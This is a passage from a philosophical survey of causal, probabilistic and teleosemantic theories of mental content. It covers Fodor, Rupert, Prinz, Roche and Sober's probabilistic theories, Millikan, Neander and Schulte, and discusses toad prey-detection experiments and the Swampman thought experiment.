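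Some causes don't fit the pattern, however. An electrode in the right part of the brain could presumably produce the state even if horses no longer could, so the electrode's power doesn't depend on the law about horses. If electrodes can produce nearly any brain state, then hardly any state meets the second condition. Lookalikes such as jadeite and nephrite are also a problem. People once could not tell these two minerals apart and called both jade. If either mineral had lost its power to cause the concept, the other would have lost it too. Because each depended on the other, the concept meant neither mineral. It could not mean *jade* either, since breaking the law about either mineral would also have broken the law about jade.

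Several critics have also asked why the dependence exists. HORSE is physically an event in the brain, and it is odd that cows in the dark can cause this event only because horses can. The natural explanation is that HORSE means *horse* and the woman takes the cow for a horse. But this explanation relies on meaning, which Fodor wanted the dependence to explain. A defender can say that the theory needs only the dependence, whatever its source. I would accept that if someone could describe a source that did not involve meaning, but it is hard to think of one.

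The Stopping Problem is harder for the theory. Suppose, unrealistically, that horses cause HORSE through just one retinal pattern. If that pattern could no longer cause HORSE, neither could horses. But if horses came to look different, they would stop causing HORSE, while the old pattern would still cause it, whatever produced the pattern. The law about horses therefore depends on the law about the pattern and not the other way round, so Fodor's conditions imply that HORSE means the pattern rather than horses.

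Fodor discussed this difficulty in 1990 and gave two reasons for denying that his theory leads to contents of this kind. Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge his reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. The example does rest on an assumption that favours the critic, because real horses cause HORSE through many patterns on the retina and in the ear. If one pattern stopped causing HORSE, horses would still cause it through the others, so the law about horses doesn't depend on any one pattern.

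That rules out a single pattern as the content of HORSE, but it doesn't make horses the content. If horses came to look and sound different, each of the old patterns would still cause HORSE, so the laws about patterns don't depend on the law about horses. The law about how horses look doesn't depend on the law about how they sound, either. So there is no law that all the others depend on, and by Fodor's conditions HORSE has no meaning.

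Quine's Problem also remains. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton, 1997) discusses Fodor's later attempt to distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. Because the two always occur together, he also appealed to facts about which inferences a person accepts. An ear can be part of both a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit. So someone whose words stood for parts would sometimes accept "that is a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit", while someone whose words stood for wholes would not. This approach may work, but it relies on more than causal relations between the mind and the world.

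### The most efficient cause

A theorist can also ask which kind of thing is *best* at producing the state. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, measures this with a *success rate*:

**success rate of kind K for term t = (times Ks caused t) ÷ (times Ks caused any term at all)**

A "term" here is a symbol in thought, such as HORSE. If horses have made someone think something on 100 occasions, and the thoughts included HORSE on 45 of those occasions, then horses have a success rate of 0.45 for HORSE. A term applies to the natural kind with the highest success rate for that term.

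The kind that causes a term most often need not be the one with the highest success rate. If members of one kind cause the term on 4 of 6 occasions and members of another on 3 of 3, the term applies to the second kind. Rupert estimates that horses might cause only 5% of his HORSE thoughts, since most arise from conversation or from other thoughts. But when a horse causes him to have a thought, that thought nearly always includes HORSE, so the success rate for horses is probably above 99%.

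Cows have a low success rate for HORSE because they usually cause COW. *Cow on a dark night* might have a much higher rate, if the woman nearly always mistakes such cows for horses, but the restriction to natural kinds excludes both it and the disjunction *horse or cow on a dark night*. Rupert also uses success rates to rule out remote causes such as the heart. The woman's heart helps to cause every HORSE token, since she would have no thoughts if it weren't beating, but it helps to cause all her other thoughts too, so its success rate for HORSE is tiny. The same argument would apply to light, which plays a part in everything she sees.

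Questions are harder to dismiss. The encyclopedia describes a child who often hears "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but has rarely met a pig. The question may prompt PIG more reliably than pigs do. If types of question count as natural kinds, the theory implies that the child's concept is about the question.

Retinal patterns could score higher than horses on this measure if Rupert's theory allowed them as candidates for the content of HORSE. Whenever someone sees a horse and thinks HORSE, a retinal pattern has also produced the thought. But if an odd view of a horse produces a different pattern, and she thinks only COW, the success rate of horses falls while that of the usual pattern doesn't. The encyclopedia suggests that Rupert could exclude patterns because they aren't natural kinds, and that this may be his only way to avoid the problem. This reply is fragile, since Rupert is willing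 to count being an object as a natural property, partly because physicists study the changes between solid and other phases. Neuroscientists study types of neural activity, so a critic could ask why some of these shouldn't count too.

The theory also covers only simple terms for natural kinds, and only when the thinker has no intentions about what the term should stand for. Rupert thinks an infant's concept OBJECT probably qualifies, but an adult's HORSE probably doesn't.

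Rupert's measure runs from world to head, in terminology he takes from Hartry Field. A high rate means that horses tend to produce HORSE, but not that a horse is there when someone thinks HORSE. Dretske's measure runs from head to world. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that neither is preferable in general, because an animal's needs vary. If food is scarce and false alarms are harmless, an animal does well with a state that prey reliably triggers, even if many other things trigger it too. If a false alarm means attacking a predator, the animal needs a state that seldom occurs without prey. Rupert replies that even a low success rate is enough for his theory, provided that every other natural kind has a lower one.

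### Nearby possible worlds

Jesse Prinz tried to combine the strengths of Dretske's theory and Fodor's. Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, states his view as two conditions. A concept C refers to Xs if and only if

1. an X was the first thing to cause C, and
2. Xs cause C in all the nearby possible worlds in which the person has C.

A possible world is a way things could have been, and nearby worlds differ little from the actual one. If horses had been slightly taller, or the woman's eyesight slightly different, horses would still have made her think HORSE.

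The second condition is too weak by itself. If a liquid other than H₂O fills the ponds in some nearby world, it may cause WATER there as reliably as H₂O does here. The first condition is meant to exclude such lookalikes. If the woman formed HORSE when she met a horse, a cow on a dark night was not its first cause, so HORSE doesn't refer to cows on dark nights.

The two conditions don't rule out the disjunctive content, however. Artiga's objection uses the example of a person with a concept of monarch butterflies. The monarch that first caused the concept was also a butterfly and an insect, and wherever monarchs cause the concept, butterflies and insects do too. The same reasoning applies to HORSE. Anything that is a horse is also a horse-or-cow-on-a-dark-night, so the first horse the woman met satisfies both conditions for the disjunctive content.

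Prinz added a test of whether monarchs would still cause the concept if they looked different. If they would, the concept stands for a kind; otherwise it stands for an appearance. This might separate monarchs from monarch-looking things, but it can't choose between monarchs, butterflies and insects, because all three are kinds. On Prinz's behalf, Artiga considers a more general test of whether one candidate would still cause the concept in the nearest worlds where it occurs without the other. If butterflies that aren't monarchs don't cause the concept, it doesn't refer to butterflies. This improves on Prinz's test in the butterfly case, but it favours the disjunction in the case of HORSE. A horse-or-cow-on-a-dark-night that isn't a horse is a cow on a dark night, which does cause HORSE.

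In an earlier draft, *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, Artiga (2012) quotes Prinz's claim that the second condition excludes images on the retina, but sees no reason why it should. The retinal pattern that a monarch produces also causes the concept in nearby worlds, as does the neural activity that follows. The first condition doesn't exclude the pattern either, since the first monarch had its effect through such a pattern.

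The emphasis on the first cause creates its own problem. If a caiman first prompted someone's concept and crocodiles have prompted it ever since, the concept would seem to be about crocodiles by now, but on Prinz's theory it refers to caimans and the person has been wrong for years. Prinz can say that a new concept replaced the old one at some point. If the replacement happened at the first crocodile, every unfamiliar cause would create a new concept and nobody would ever make a mistake. If it happened later, the meaning would have to change suddenly at one encounter, though we would expect it to change gradually.

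Artiga's last worry is the one critics raise against Fodor. Our confidence that monarchs would still cause MONARCH in nearby possible worlds may come from already taking MONARCH to mean *monarch*.

### Two rules that pull in opposite directions

Each of these theories uses something besides probabilities, such as a teacher's lessons, an order among laws, a list of natural kinds, or a first encounter. Roche and Sober ask how much a theory can explain with probabilities alone. They define a *purely probabilistic causal theory* as one that determines a state's content using only a list of candidate contents, all of them about things that can cause the state, and a probability distribution over the state and those candidates.

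The probabilities can't be anyone's degrees of belief, because beliefs already have content. They must be objective, though Roche and Sober don't choose among the accounts of objective probability. The theory requires only that the probabilities exist, so nobody needs to know them or to have counted the relevant encounters.

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose the woman meets 100 horses and 50 cows in the dark. Her HORSE state, H, occurs when she meets 90 of the horses and 15 of the cows, and at no other time. On 60 of these 105 occasions, H comes with a side-on retinal pattern, and on the other 45 it comes with a head-on pattern. Neither pattern ever occurs without H.

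| Candidate content X | P(H given X) | P(X given H) |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 90/100 = 0.90 | 90/105 = 0.86 |
| Cow in the dark | 15/50 = 0.30 | 15/105 = 0.14 |
| Horse or cow in the dark | 105/150 = 0.70 | 105/105 = 1.00 |
| Side-on pattern | 60/60 = 1.00 | 60/105 = 0.57 |
| Head-on pattern | 45/45 = 1.00 | 45/105 = 0.43 |
| Either pattern | 105/105 = 1.00 | 105/105 = 1.00 |

One natural rule is to choose the candidate that most reliably produces the state, which is the one with the highest P(H given X). This is close to Rupert's idea, except that he leaves out encounters that prompt no thought at all. In the case of the cow in the dark, the rule correctly favors *horse* over *horse or cow*, by 0.90 to 0.70, because adding an unreliable cause to a reliable one lowers the average. But both retinal patterns have a higher probability than *horse*. Ten horses failed to produce the state, perhaps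 because they were too far away, and no pattern formed in those cases, so the failures don't count against the patterns.

Another rule is to choose the X with the highest P(X given H), which is the thing the state most reliably indicates. *Horse*, at 0.86, scores higher than any single retinal pattern, because she sees horses from more than one angle and no one pattern is present every time. But *horse or cow* scores 1.00, and a disjunction can never score lower than either of its parts on this measure.

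The last row of the table shows that the two patterns taken together score 1.00 on both measures, so they rank first under any rule that rewards high scores on both. Multiplying the two scores, for example, puts *horse* (0.77) ahead of *horse or cow* (0.70) and the separate patterns (0.57 and 0.43), but behind the two patterns together. Even P(X given H) therefore succeeds against the patterns only when they are considered one at a time. Roche and Sober make the same point in reply to a referee who suggested that the variety of retinal states could rescue distal content.

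If we excluded "either pattern" from the list of candidates, our choice of candidates would rule out the disjunctive content, rather than the probabilities. We would also need a reason for the exclusion that still allows concepts like SIBLING, which applies to anyone who is a brother or a sister.

### Eight theories and their hybrids

Roche and Sober examine eight basic theories, including these two rules, which they label T6 and T5. The table gives the condition under which each theory assigns content X to state H, and whether the theory can handle each problem.

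| Theory | H has content X if and only if | Disjunction Problem | Stopping Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | P(X given H) = 1 | No | No |
| T2 | P(H given X) = 1 | Yes | No |
| T3 | P(X given H) > P(X) | Yes | No |
| T4 | P(H given X) > P(H) | Yes | No |
| T5 | P(X given H) is higher than for any rival | No | Yes |
| T6 | P(H given X) is higher than for any rival | Yes | No |
| T7 | P(X given H) − P(X) is higher than for any rival | Yes | No |
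| T8 | P(H given X) − P(H) is higher than for any rival | Yes | No |

Dretske's work inspired T1 to T4, and Rupert's inspired T5 and T6. T7 and T8 derive from theories by Chris Eliasmith and Marius Usher, in which a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical connection with. T3 and T4 are equivalent, because if horses make the state more likely, the state makes horses more likely, so Roche and Sober count seven basic theories. I think they could have counted six, because T8 always agrees with T6. T8 subtracts the same number, P(H), from every candidate's score, which can't change the order of the scores.

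They build hybrids from the seven basic theories by joining the conditions of two or more with "and" or with "or". There are 120 ways to choose two or more theories from seven, so this yields 120 hybrids of each sort, 240 in all. None of the basic theories or hybrids can handle both problems.

This is a strong negative result because the test was so easy. A theory could pass with a single suitable probability distribution, however unrealistic. Roche and Sober therefore treat a pass as a minor victory and a failure as fatal. Some of the passes look very minor. In the distribution that shows T7 coping with a disjunction, the unwanted cause, unlike a cow in the dark, makes the state *less* likely. The state's probability is about 0.45 overall but 0.15 when that cause is present.

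T5's success with the Stopping Problem is similarly limited. Roche and Sober demonstrate it with a probability distribution in which, given the state, the right content has a probability of 0.676, the more distal cause 0.637 and the more proximal cause 0.632. The proximal cause's probability can be that low only because the state often occurs without that cause. If the proximal candidate covers every pattern that could lead to the state, as "either pattern" did in the invented case, its probability given the state is 1 and T5 fails.

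We can see why T6 must fail the Stopping Problem by writing C for the occurrence of the proximal cause. Horses affect the state only through C, so

**P(H given horse) = P(C given horse) × P(H given C) + P(no C given horse) × P(H given no C).**

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the state's probability when the pattern occurs, P(H given C), and its probability when the pattern doesn't. This average is lower than P(H given C) because the state is more likely with the pattern than without it, and some horses fail to produce the pattern. So the state is more probable given the pattern than given the horse in every case that fits Roche and Sober's description of a causal chain. T2 also fails, because the same inequality keeps P(H given horse) below 1.

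Marc Artiga and Miguel Ángel Sebastián had made a related point without a proof. Researchers usually take the fusiform face area, a region of the brain, to represent faces. If activity there has a close statistical connection with faces, it will normally have an even closer one with earlier activity in the visual system. A theory on which brain activity represents whatever it is most closely connected with would then imply that this region represents another part of the brain.

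The result doesn't directly refute Fodor or Prinz, because Fodor relies on an order among laws and Prinz on a first encounter, and a purely probabilistic theory can use neither. It also doesn't cover Dretske's appeal to training or Rupert's to natural kinds. But it does show that these theories must rely heavily on such additions, most of which were designed with the Disjunction Problem in mind.

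### Three ways to resist the result

Roche and Sober consider whether the theories fail because they are too strong. Each theory gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for having a certain content. If the condition is only sufficient, the theory can no longer rule out any contents, and both problems return. If the condition is only necessary, the theory can rule out candidate contents until one is left. But each theory weakened this way succeeds and fails in exactly the same cases as the original.

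They also try different measures of how closely a state and its cause are associated. Fodor and Dretske use "correlation" to mean a conditional probability, but a statistical correlation also depends on how common each thing is. A state can have a higher statistical correlation with *horse* than with *horse or cow*. But its correlation with the proximal cause is always higher than its correlation with the horse.

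Mutual information does no better. It measures how much we learn on average about one matter by finding out about another. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that a signal can't gain information about its source as it passes along a chain. So we learn at least as much about the state by finding out whether the pattern occurred as by finding out whether a horse was there.

The remaining option is to change how we measure the support that a state gives to a candidate content. T7 uses the difference between P(X given H) and P(X). If we square both probabilities before subtracting, we get a theory that Roche and Sober call T11, with the score

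**P(X given H)² − P(X)².**

Surprisingly, T11 passes both tests. On the distribution for the Disjunction Problem, the right content scores 0.123 and its rivals score below zero. On the distribution for the Stopping Problem, the right content scores 0.393, the proximal cause 0.377 and the distal cause 0.277.

Roche and Sober don't believe T11. There is no reason to square the probabilities instead of cubing them, and the theory fails on a slightly more realistic version of the Disjunction Problem. Suppose we require that horses and cows in the dark each make the state more likely, as they do in the woman's case. Then the score for *horse or cow* is greater than the scores for *horse* and *cow* combined, so the disjunction always scores highest. T3 and T7 also fail this version, because T3 accepts all three contents and under T7 the disjunction's score is the sum of the other two.

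Even so, Roche and Sober take some encouragement from T11, because it shows that their result doesn't cover every purely probabilistic theory. They compare the search for such a theory to explaining the traits of organisms by natural selection, which biologists don't give up whenever one explanation fails. In the discussion that followed Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, however, Egan wrote that neither informational nor function-based theories pick out contents as determinate as mental representation seems to need, and she doubted that minor changes would help. Eric Thomson replied that nobody had ever thought information was sufficient for content, and that Dretske's project was to find out what to add to it.

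## Solutions that add biological function

In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián attribute the failures of recent informational theories to their reliance on information alone. One common addition is biological function, and theories on which content depends on functions are called *teleosemantic*. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* dates them to the mid-1980s, when Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published the founding works.

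### How a function makes room for error

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Most teleosemantic theorists say that a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured parts of that type. Animals now have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive and breed. Some theorists count only fairly recent selection, because a penguin's flippers descend from limbs once used for flight, which is no longer their function.

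A part of an organism can have a function that it fails to perform. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any. Having this function doesn't imply that the gland has a duty, or that someone designed it for a purpose.

If content depends on function, the only causes of a state that matter are those that help explain why selection favoured the mechanism. When something else causes the state, the state can be false.

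Humans presumably did not evolve an inborn concept of horses, so the concept HORSE must get its function in some other way. Papineau agrees with Dretske that learning can supply functions. Garson argues that selection among connections within a single brain can also supply them, and Millikan holds that a new state can inherit a function from the mechanism that produced it.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that teleosemantics can't explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything, because it describes systems already organised to do so. Wu finds this problem in Dretske's account of learning, on which a structure can acquire the function of indicating something only if the system already has a suitable causal organisation. But that organisation need not be representational. Selection could favour a cell that makes an animal snap at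 passing objects even if the cell represented nothing when it first appeared. Wu may still be right that a system needs much more before it uses its states in ways that depend on what they are about.

### What toads snap at

Teleosemantic theorists usually test their views on frogs and toads, because neurobiologists have studied how these animals catch prey. In the 1950s some researchers proposed that one type of cell in the frog's retina was a "bug detector". Later researchers found no type of retinal cell in frogs or toads that responds specifically to prey. Recognising prey takes further processing, much of it in the optic tectum, a midbrain region that receives signals from the eyes.

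In the best-known experiments, researchers moved a piece of black cardboard past a toad at constant speed and counted the toad's attempts to catch it in 30 seconds. They started with a small square and enlarged it in three ways, using sides of 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 40 mm.

- When they lengthened the shape along its direction of movement, so that it travelled like a worm, the toad tried to catch it more often, up to a limit.
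- When they lengthened it across its direction of movement, so that it travelled like an upright post, the toad tried less often.
- When they enlarged both sides together, the two effects interacted. Toads tend to avoid large, compact moving objects, as they would a predator.

The experimenters also recorded the activity of single cells in the tectum, including a type called T5(2), which responds to objects in a patch of the visual field 20 to 30 degrees wide. In one recording from a freely moving toad, a 2.5 by 20 mm bar passed lengthwise through this patch. The cell fired a strong burst just before the toad turned towards the bar. When the same bar passed upright, the cell fired very weakly and the toad didn't try to catch it.

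The experimenters then damaged the pretectum, a neighbouring region that normally inhibits these cells. Afterwards the same cell fired strongly when the upright bar passed, and the toad turned towards it.

The bar was the same in each case and was never food, so the healthy toad was responding to the bar's shape in relation to its movement. T5(2) cells probably don't control prey-catching alone. Several types of cell seem to act together, and T5(2) cells respond only very weakly in a toad that has just eaten its fill. Philosophers simplify when they treat T5(2) activity as the toad's only representation of its prey.

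### Neander on how a state arises

According to Karen Neander, a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something, and it can have the function of responding in a certain way because selection favoured it for doing so.

A worm is small, elongated and moving lengthwise, and it is also food. To find out which of these properties the toad responds to, we have to consider what would have happened if the worm had lacked some of them. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, sets out Neander's test. The toad responds to the shape and movement rather than to the food if

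1. the state would have occurred if the object had had that shape and movement without being food, and
2. the state would not have occurred if the object had been food without that shape and movement.

The cardboard strips satisfy the first condition, and Balthazar thinks the experiments also confirm the second. The system can't have the function of responding to nutritional value, because selection can't favour a sensitivity that no past toad had. So T5(2) activity means that something small and elongated is moving lengthwise. The corresponding state in a frog, which snaps at a wider range of small things, means roughly that something small, dark and moving is there.

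### Theories about how a state is used

Millikan's theory gives a larger role to the mechanism that uses the state. She describes a representation as a message from a *producer* to a *consumer*, where selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it splashes its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped past beavers when there was danger at the time and place of the splash, and wasted their energy when there wasn't. So the splash means that there is danger here and now.

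The same reasoning applies inside a frog:

1. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes it.
2. The consumer's function is to provide food, since that is how it helped the frog's ancestors.
3. On the occasions when it did so, there was food where the signal led the frog to aim, and this explains how snapping fed the frog.
4. So the signal means that there is food there.

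On Millikan's theory, a frog's signal can represent food without guaranteeing it or even making it very probable. The signal only had to coincide with food often enough to benefit past frogs. Her theory therefore avoids the problem of choosing background conditions under which Dretske's probabilities equal 1.

Papineau's original theory begins with desires. A desire's content is the effect it has the function of producing, and a belief's content is the condition that guarantees the success of actions based on it. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge because of a certain belief, the belief's content is that there is food in the fridge, since that would make the trip succeed. According to Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics*, all representations have truth conditions in common, and this theory derives those conditions from the success of actions.

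However, success usually depends on several beliefs, including beliefs about where the fridge is, and on conditions such as gravity, about which the person may have no beliefs. It is also difficult to say what a desire represents. The desire for food normally leads to eating, then nutrient uptake, then greater fitness, and selection favoured it for all of these. Papineau replied that a desire's function is its most immediate effect at a suitable level of description, but critics doubt that this settles its content. In 2016 he extended the theory to animals without beliefs and desires, proposing that their states represent whatever condition ensures that the resulting behaviour performs its function. For the frog, that condition would presumably be the presence of food.

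Nicholas Shea's *varitel semantics* begins with what a whole system achieves. The outcome must be *robust*, meaning that the system produces it from different inputs and in different circumstances. Natural selection, learning, or the outcome's past contribution to the system's own survival must also have *stabilised* the system's production of that outcome. Finally, the system's inner parts must stand in useful relations to the outside world. Some of these relations involve correlation, and others a match between the relations among inner states and the relations among things outside.

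Shea's notion of correlation is very weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a state p carries correlational information about q whenever

**P(q given p) ≠ P(q).**

Almost any cause of a state satisfies this condition, as does anything that makes the state less likely. Correlation therefore can't single out one content, so the explanation of the system's success must largely determine the content.

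Another toad experiment shows why it matters whether learning can supply functions. Experimenters repeatedly fed toads mealworms by hand, and the toads began to treat large moving objects, including the hand, as prey. If only natural selection supplies functions, a toad that snaps at the hand seems to be misrepresenting it. Shea can say instead that the feeding stabilised a new response, so the toad's representation may now be accurate when the hand brings a worm.

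Egan argued that the account in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* relies on an unacknowledged pragmatic element and leaves contents with nothing to explain. The account is also similar enough to Millikan's and Papineau's that it may share their difficulties.

### Properties that always went together

Fodor argued that an appeal to selection can't give the frog's state a determinate content. Suppose that in the frog's surroundings, all flies and only flies are small, dark, moving things. Then snapping at flies helps the frog exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and we can describe the mechanism's function either way. But if the state's content depends on which description we prefer, we haven't found a naturalistic basis for it.

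Neander can reply that two properties may always occur together without being equally responsible for an effect. Being a fly plays no part in stimulating the frog's visual system, and an experimenter can use a piece of cardboard to separate the properties that occurred together in the wild. Millikan can reply that being food explains how snapping benefited the frog, whereas being dark doesn't. Each reply answers Fodor, but the two assign different contents to the frog's representation.

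Other theorists have proposed further candidates. Nicholas Agar combines the properties involved in selection, while Manolo Martínez favours the natural kind that explains why these properties tend to occur together. The candidates disagree about when a frog is in error:

| Theorist | The frog's state means that there is | A small dark pellet passes | A brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|
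| Neander | something small, dark and moving | Accurate | Error |
| Millikan | food | Error | Error |
| Agar | small, dark, moving food | Error | Error |
| Martínez | a fly | Error | Error |

The last column matters because critics have worried that Neander's theory leaves too little room for error. Her theory does allow some error, since a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. But she has to accept that a healthy frog makes no perceptual mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

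The disagreement persists because selection favours a trait for a series of effects. Neander illustrated this with antelopes whose altered haemoglobin helped them absorb more oxygen. This let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture, became healthier and had more offspring. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. Similarly, it favoured the frog's mechanism both for responding to small dark moving things and for providing food. This would be true even if the two properties didn't always occur together, so the difficulty is deeper than Fodor's.

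Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would eagerly approach it. Neander's theory implies that the state represents red, which seems to explain this behaviour better.

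Millikan accepts her theory's implication. She argues that a state need not represent the properties that cause it, since a tortoise can presumably think of something as food even though nutritiousness is invisible. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorfs is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red.

Critics also say that the contents Millikan's theory assigns are too specific. An infected fly wouldn't have helped the frog, and neither would a healthy fly beside a hungry crow, so the signal might have to mean that there is uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system can't have the function of producing signals that match such a complex condition, since nothing that reaches its eyes carries information about it. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes her theory depend more on what the producer can detect, which brings it closer to Neander's.

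For perception in simple animals, Neander's approach is better supported. She and Schulte point out that, in mainstream theories of vision, the visual system represents an object's surface features before any deeper property that matters for survival. But her approach doesn't extend easily to concepts. Suppose the woman's visual state in the dark field represents a large, dark, four-legged shape. A cow has that shape, so the state is accurate, but we still have to explain why her *thought* that a horse is there is false. Neander offers her theory only for perceptual states and accepts that some concepts must work differently, since tomorrow can't cause our thoughts about it.

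Some philosophers don't think the frog's state needs a single content. Daniel Dennett regards the indeterminacy as harmless, and Karl Bergman compares it to ordinary vagueness and doubts that it spreads to human beliefs. But Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that the indeterminacy is a real problem, one existing accounts haven't solved, and proposes a version of teleosemantics based on explanation.

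### Why the function isn't to detect a retinal pattern

All these candidates are properties of something outside the animal. But a toad's visual system responds to a worm *by* responding to light and to patterns on the retina. As Balthazar notes, Neander accepts that a system selected for doing one thing by doing another was selected for doing both. So without a further condition, T5(2) activity represents the worm, the light and the retinal pattern.

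Dretske found the same difficulty in marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them, we might say that the magnets misrepresented where the safe water is. But we could also say that the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and that they did so correctly.

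On Millikan's account, the frog's state represents food, because the tongue mechanism succeeds only when there is food to catch. Retinal images and light don't feed frogs. One might object that a suitable retinal pattern was also present on every successful occasion, and that the frog wouldn't have snapped without it. Millikan can reply that the pattern explains why the frog snapped but not why snapping provided a meal. This works well for states whose function is to guide behaviour, but it also leads to the invisible contents that caused trouble in the case of the kimu.

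Neander keeps her account of how states arise and adds a condition about means and ends. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a perceptual state R represents C, and not some more proximal cause, if

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
2. where selection also favoured producing R in response to the proximal cause, it did so because this was a means to producing R in response to C, and not vice versa.

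Responding to retinal patterns helped past toads because it was a way of responding to worms, and not the other way around, so the state represents something about the worm. The theory also seems to exclude the worm's parents, which are among the state's causes, because past toads gained nothing from responding to the parents of the worm in front of them.

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that Neander's theory still fails to explain why perception represents external things. His example is toads that catch red insects for their potassium. Unlike the food value of a worm, the potassium is a cause of the toad's state, and selection favoured responding to redness as a means of responding to potassium. Neander's condition therefore implies that the state represents potassium, although she wants perception to represent visible surfaces. Price and Artiga have questioned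 whether the added condition fits her basic idea. Schulte thinks that it fits but gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including real cases of smell.

### Perceptual constancy

Schulte's own solution relies on *perceptual constancy*, the ability to perceive a property as the same while the sensory stimulation changes. A tennis ball seems to stay roughly the same size as it comes closer, although its image on the retina grows. In Schulte's example, a toad's T5(2) cells respond to an elongated object 1 cm high whether its retinal image is 2 degrees or 32 degrees high. These angles put the object about 29 cm away in the first case and less than 2 cm away in the second.

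Recordings from freely moving toads support this contrast. Retinal cells respond to the angle an object covers, but cells in the tectum respond to its actual size. If no single retinal pattern is present whenever the tectal state occurs in normal conditions, the state cannot represent any single pattern. The object outside seems to be the only common cause.

As with purely probabilistic theories, someone could still propose a long disjunction of patterns as the content. Schulte therefore adds that a state represents the most *natural*, or least disjunctive, of its normal causes. He also says that if two causes are equally natural, the state represents the more immediate one, which makes the content redness rather than potassium.

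Garson thinks the ban on disjunctions is ad hoc, and prefers a solution that Dretske proposed in 1986. A kangaroo rat might recognise a rattlesnake by sight or sound, and also be able to learn to recognise one by a new smell. Because the rat can keep adding new signs, its state has no fixed list of stimuli to represent. A fixed list of stimuli does trigger the state at any one moment, but Garson holds that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever stimuli the rat has learned to use, not to that list.

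Dretske's solution seems to leave another proximal candidate, since "a stimulus that learning has recruited" describes something at the senses without listing particular stimuli. It also appears to deny determinate content to inborn perceptual systems that can't learn new signs. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) rejects Garson's criticisms and argues that the alternative has an empirical problem and a problem about functions that change.

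Balthazar raises a more basic objection to Schulte from how constancy works. The visual system has direct access only to the stimulation it receives. To recover a stable colour or size, it has to use some feature of the stimulation that usually stays constant when the colour or size does.

Balthazar describes a simple visual system that treats the brightest region of an image as white. If a white surface reflects all the light that falls on it and a grey surface reflects half, they might send 9 and 4.5 units of light to the eye in strong light, and 3 and 1.5 in weak light. The white surface produces the brightest region in both conditions, so it looks white in both. But if the white surface is in weak light and the grey one is in strong light, they send 3 and 4.5 units, and the grey surface wrongly looks white.

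So whenever the system correctly registered white, one proximal fact was also present, namely that a certain region was the brightest. This fact is a relation between regions, not a disjunction of light levels, and selection could have favoured responding to it just as it favoured responding to white surfaces. The same may apply to toads. They seem to estimate distance partly from how images shift as they move, and a particular combination of image size and shift could accompany every object of a given size.

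Schulte might say that a surface's colour is a more natural property than a relation between regions of an image. Balthazar replies that the causes of colour are relational too. An electron in a surface absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's current energy level and a vacant higher one. So it is hard to see why the relation at the surface should count as more natural than the one in the light.

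Neander's condition handles the brightest-region case better, because responding to the brightest region was useful only as a means of responding to white surfaces. But her condition then needs a restriction to keep content from extending to the potassium, and Schulte's preference for immediate causes would favour the brightest region again unless something had already excluded that region. We can state the principle we want, that content extends outwards from the retina as far as the insect's surface and no further, but selection alone doesn't seem to explain why content should stop there.

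### Swampman

If functions depend on history, then so does content. In 1987 Donald Davidson drew attention to an unwelcome consequence of historical theories with a thought experiment about *Swampman*. Particles collide in a swamp and, by coincidence, form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate behaves just as Davidson would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On a historical account of functions, his parts have no functions, so on standard teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions.

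Perhaps Swampman can't think about the people he seems to remember, since, like Strawson's Louis, he has never had contact with them. It is much harder to believe that he can't see a chair as he walks round it. The simple causal rule gives content to his perceptions of the chair, because chairs cause the relevant states in him as they do in other people.

Swampman's conscious experience makes the verdict even harder to accept. Many philosophers think that consciousness depends only on a person's present physical state. If so, red things look the same to Swampman as they do to Davidson, and if something looks red to Swampman, he seems to represent it as red. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that consciousness depends only on present physical state. Neander and Papineau instead deny that conscious experience must involve genuine representation.

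Millikan and Neander also compare content to water. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, even though such water is impossible because water *is* H₂O. Similarly, we can imagine that Swampman has thoughts even if thoughts require a history. The comparison shows that a strong intuition can be wrong. But chemists had independent evidence about water, and teleosemantics would need comparable success elsewhere to justify rejecting the intuition about Swampman.

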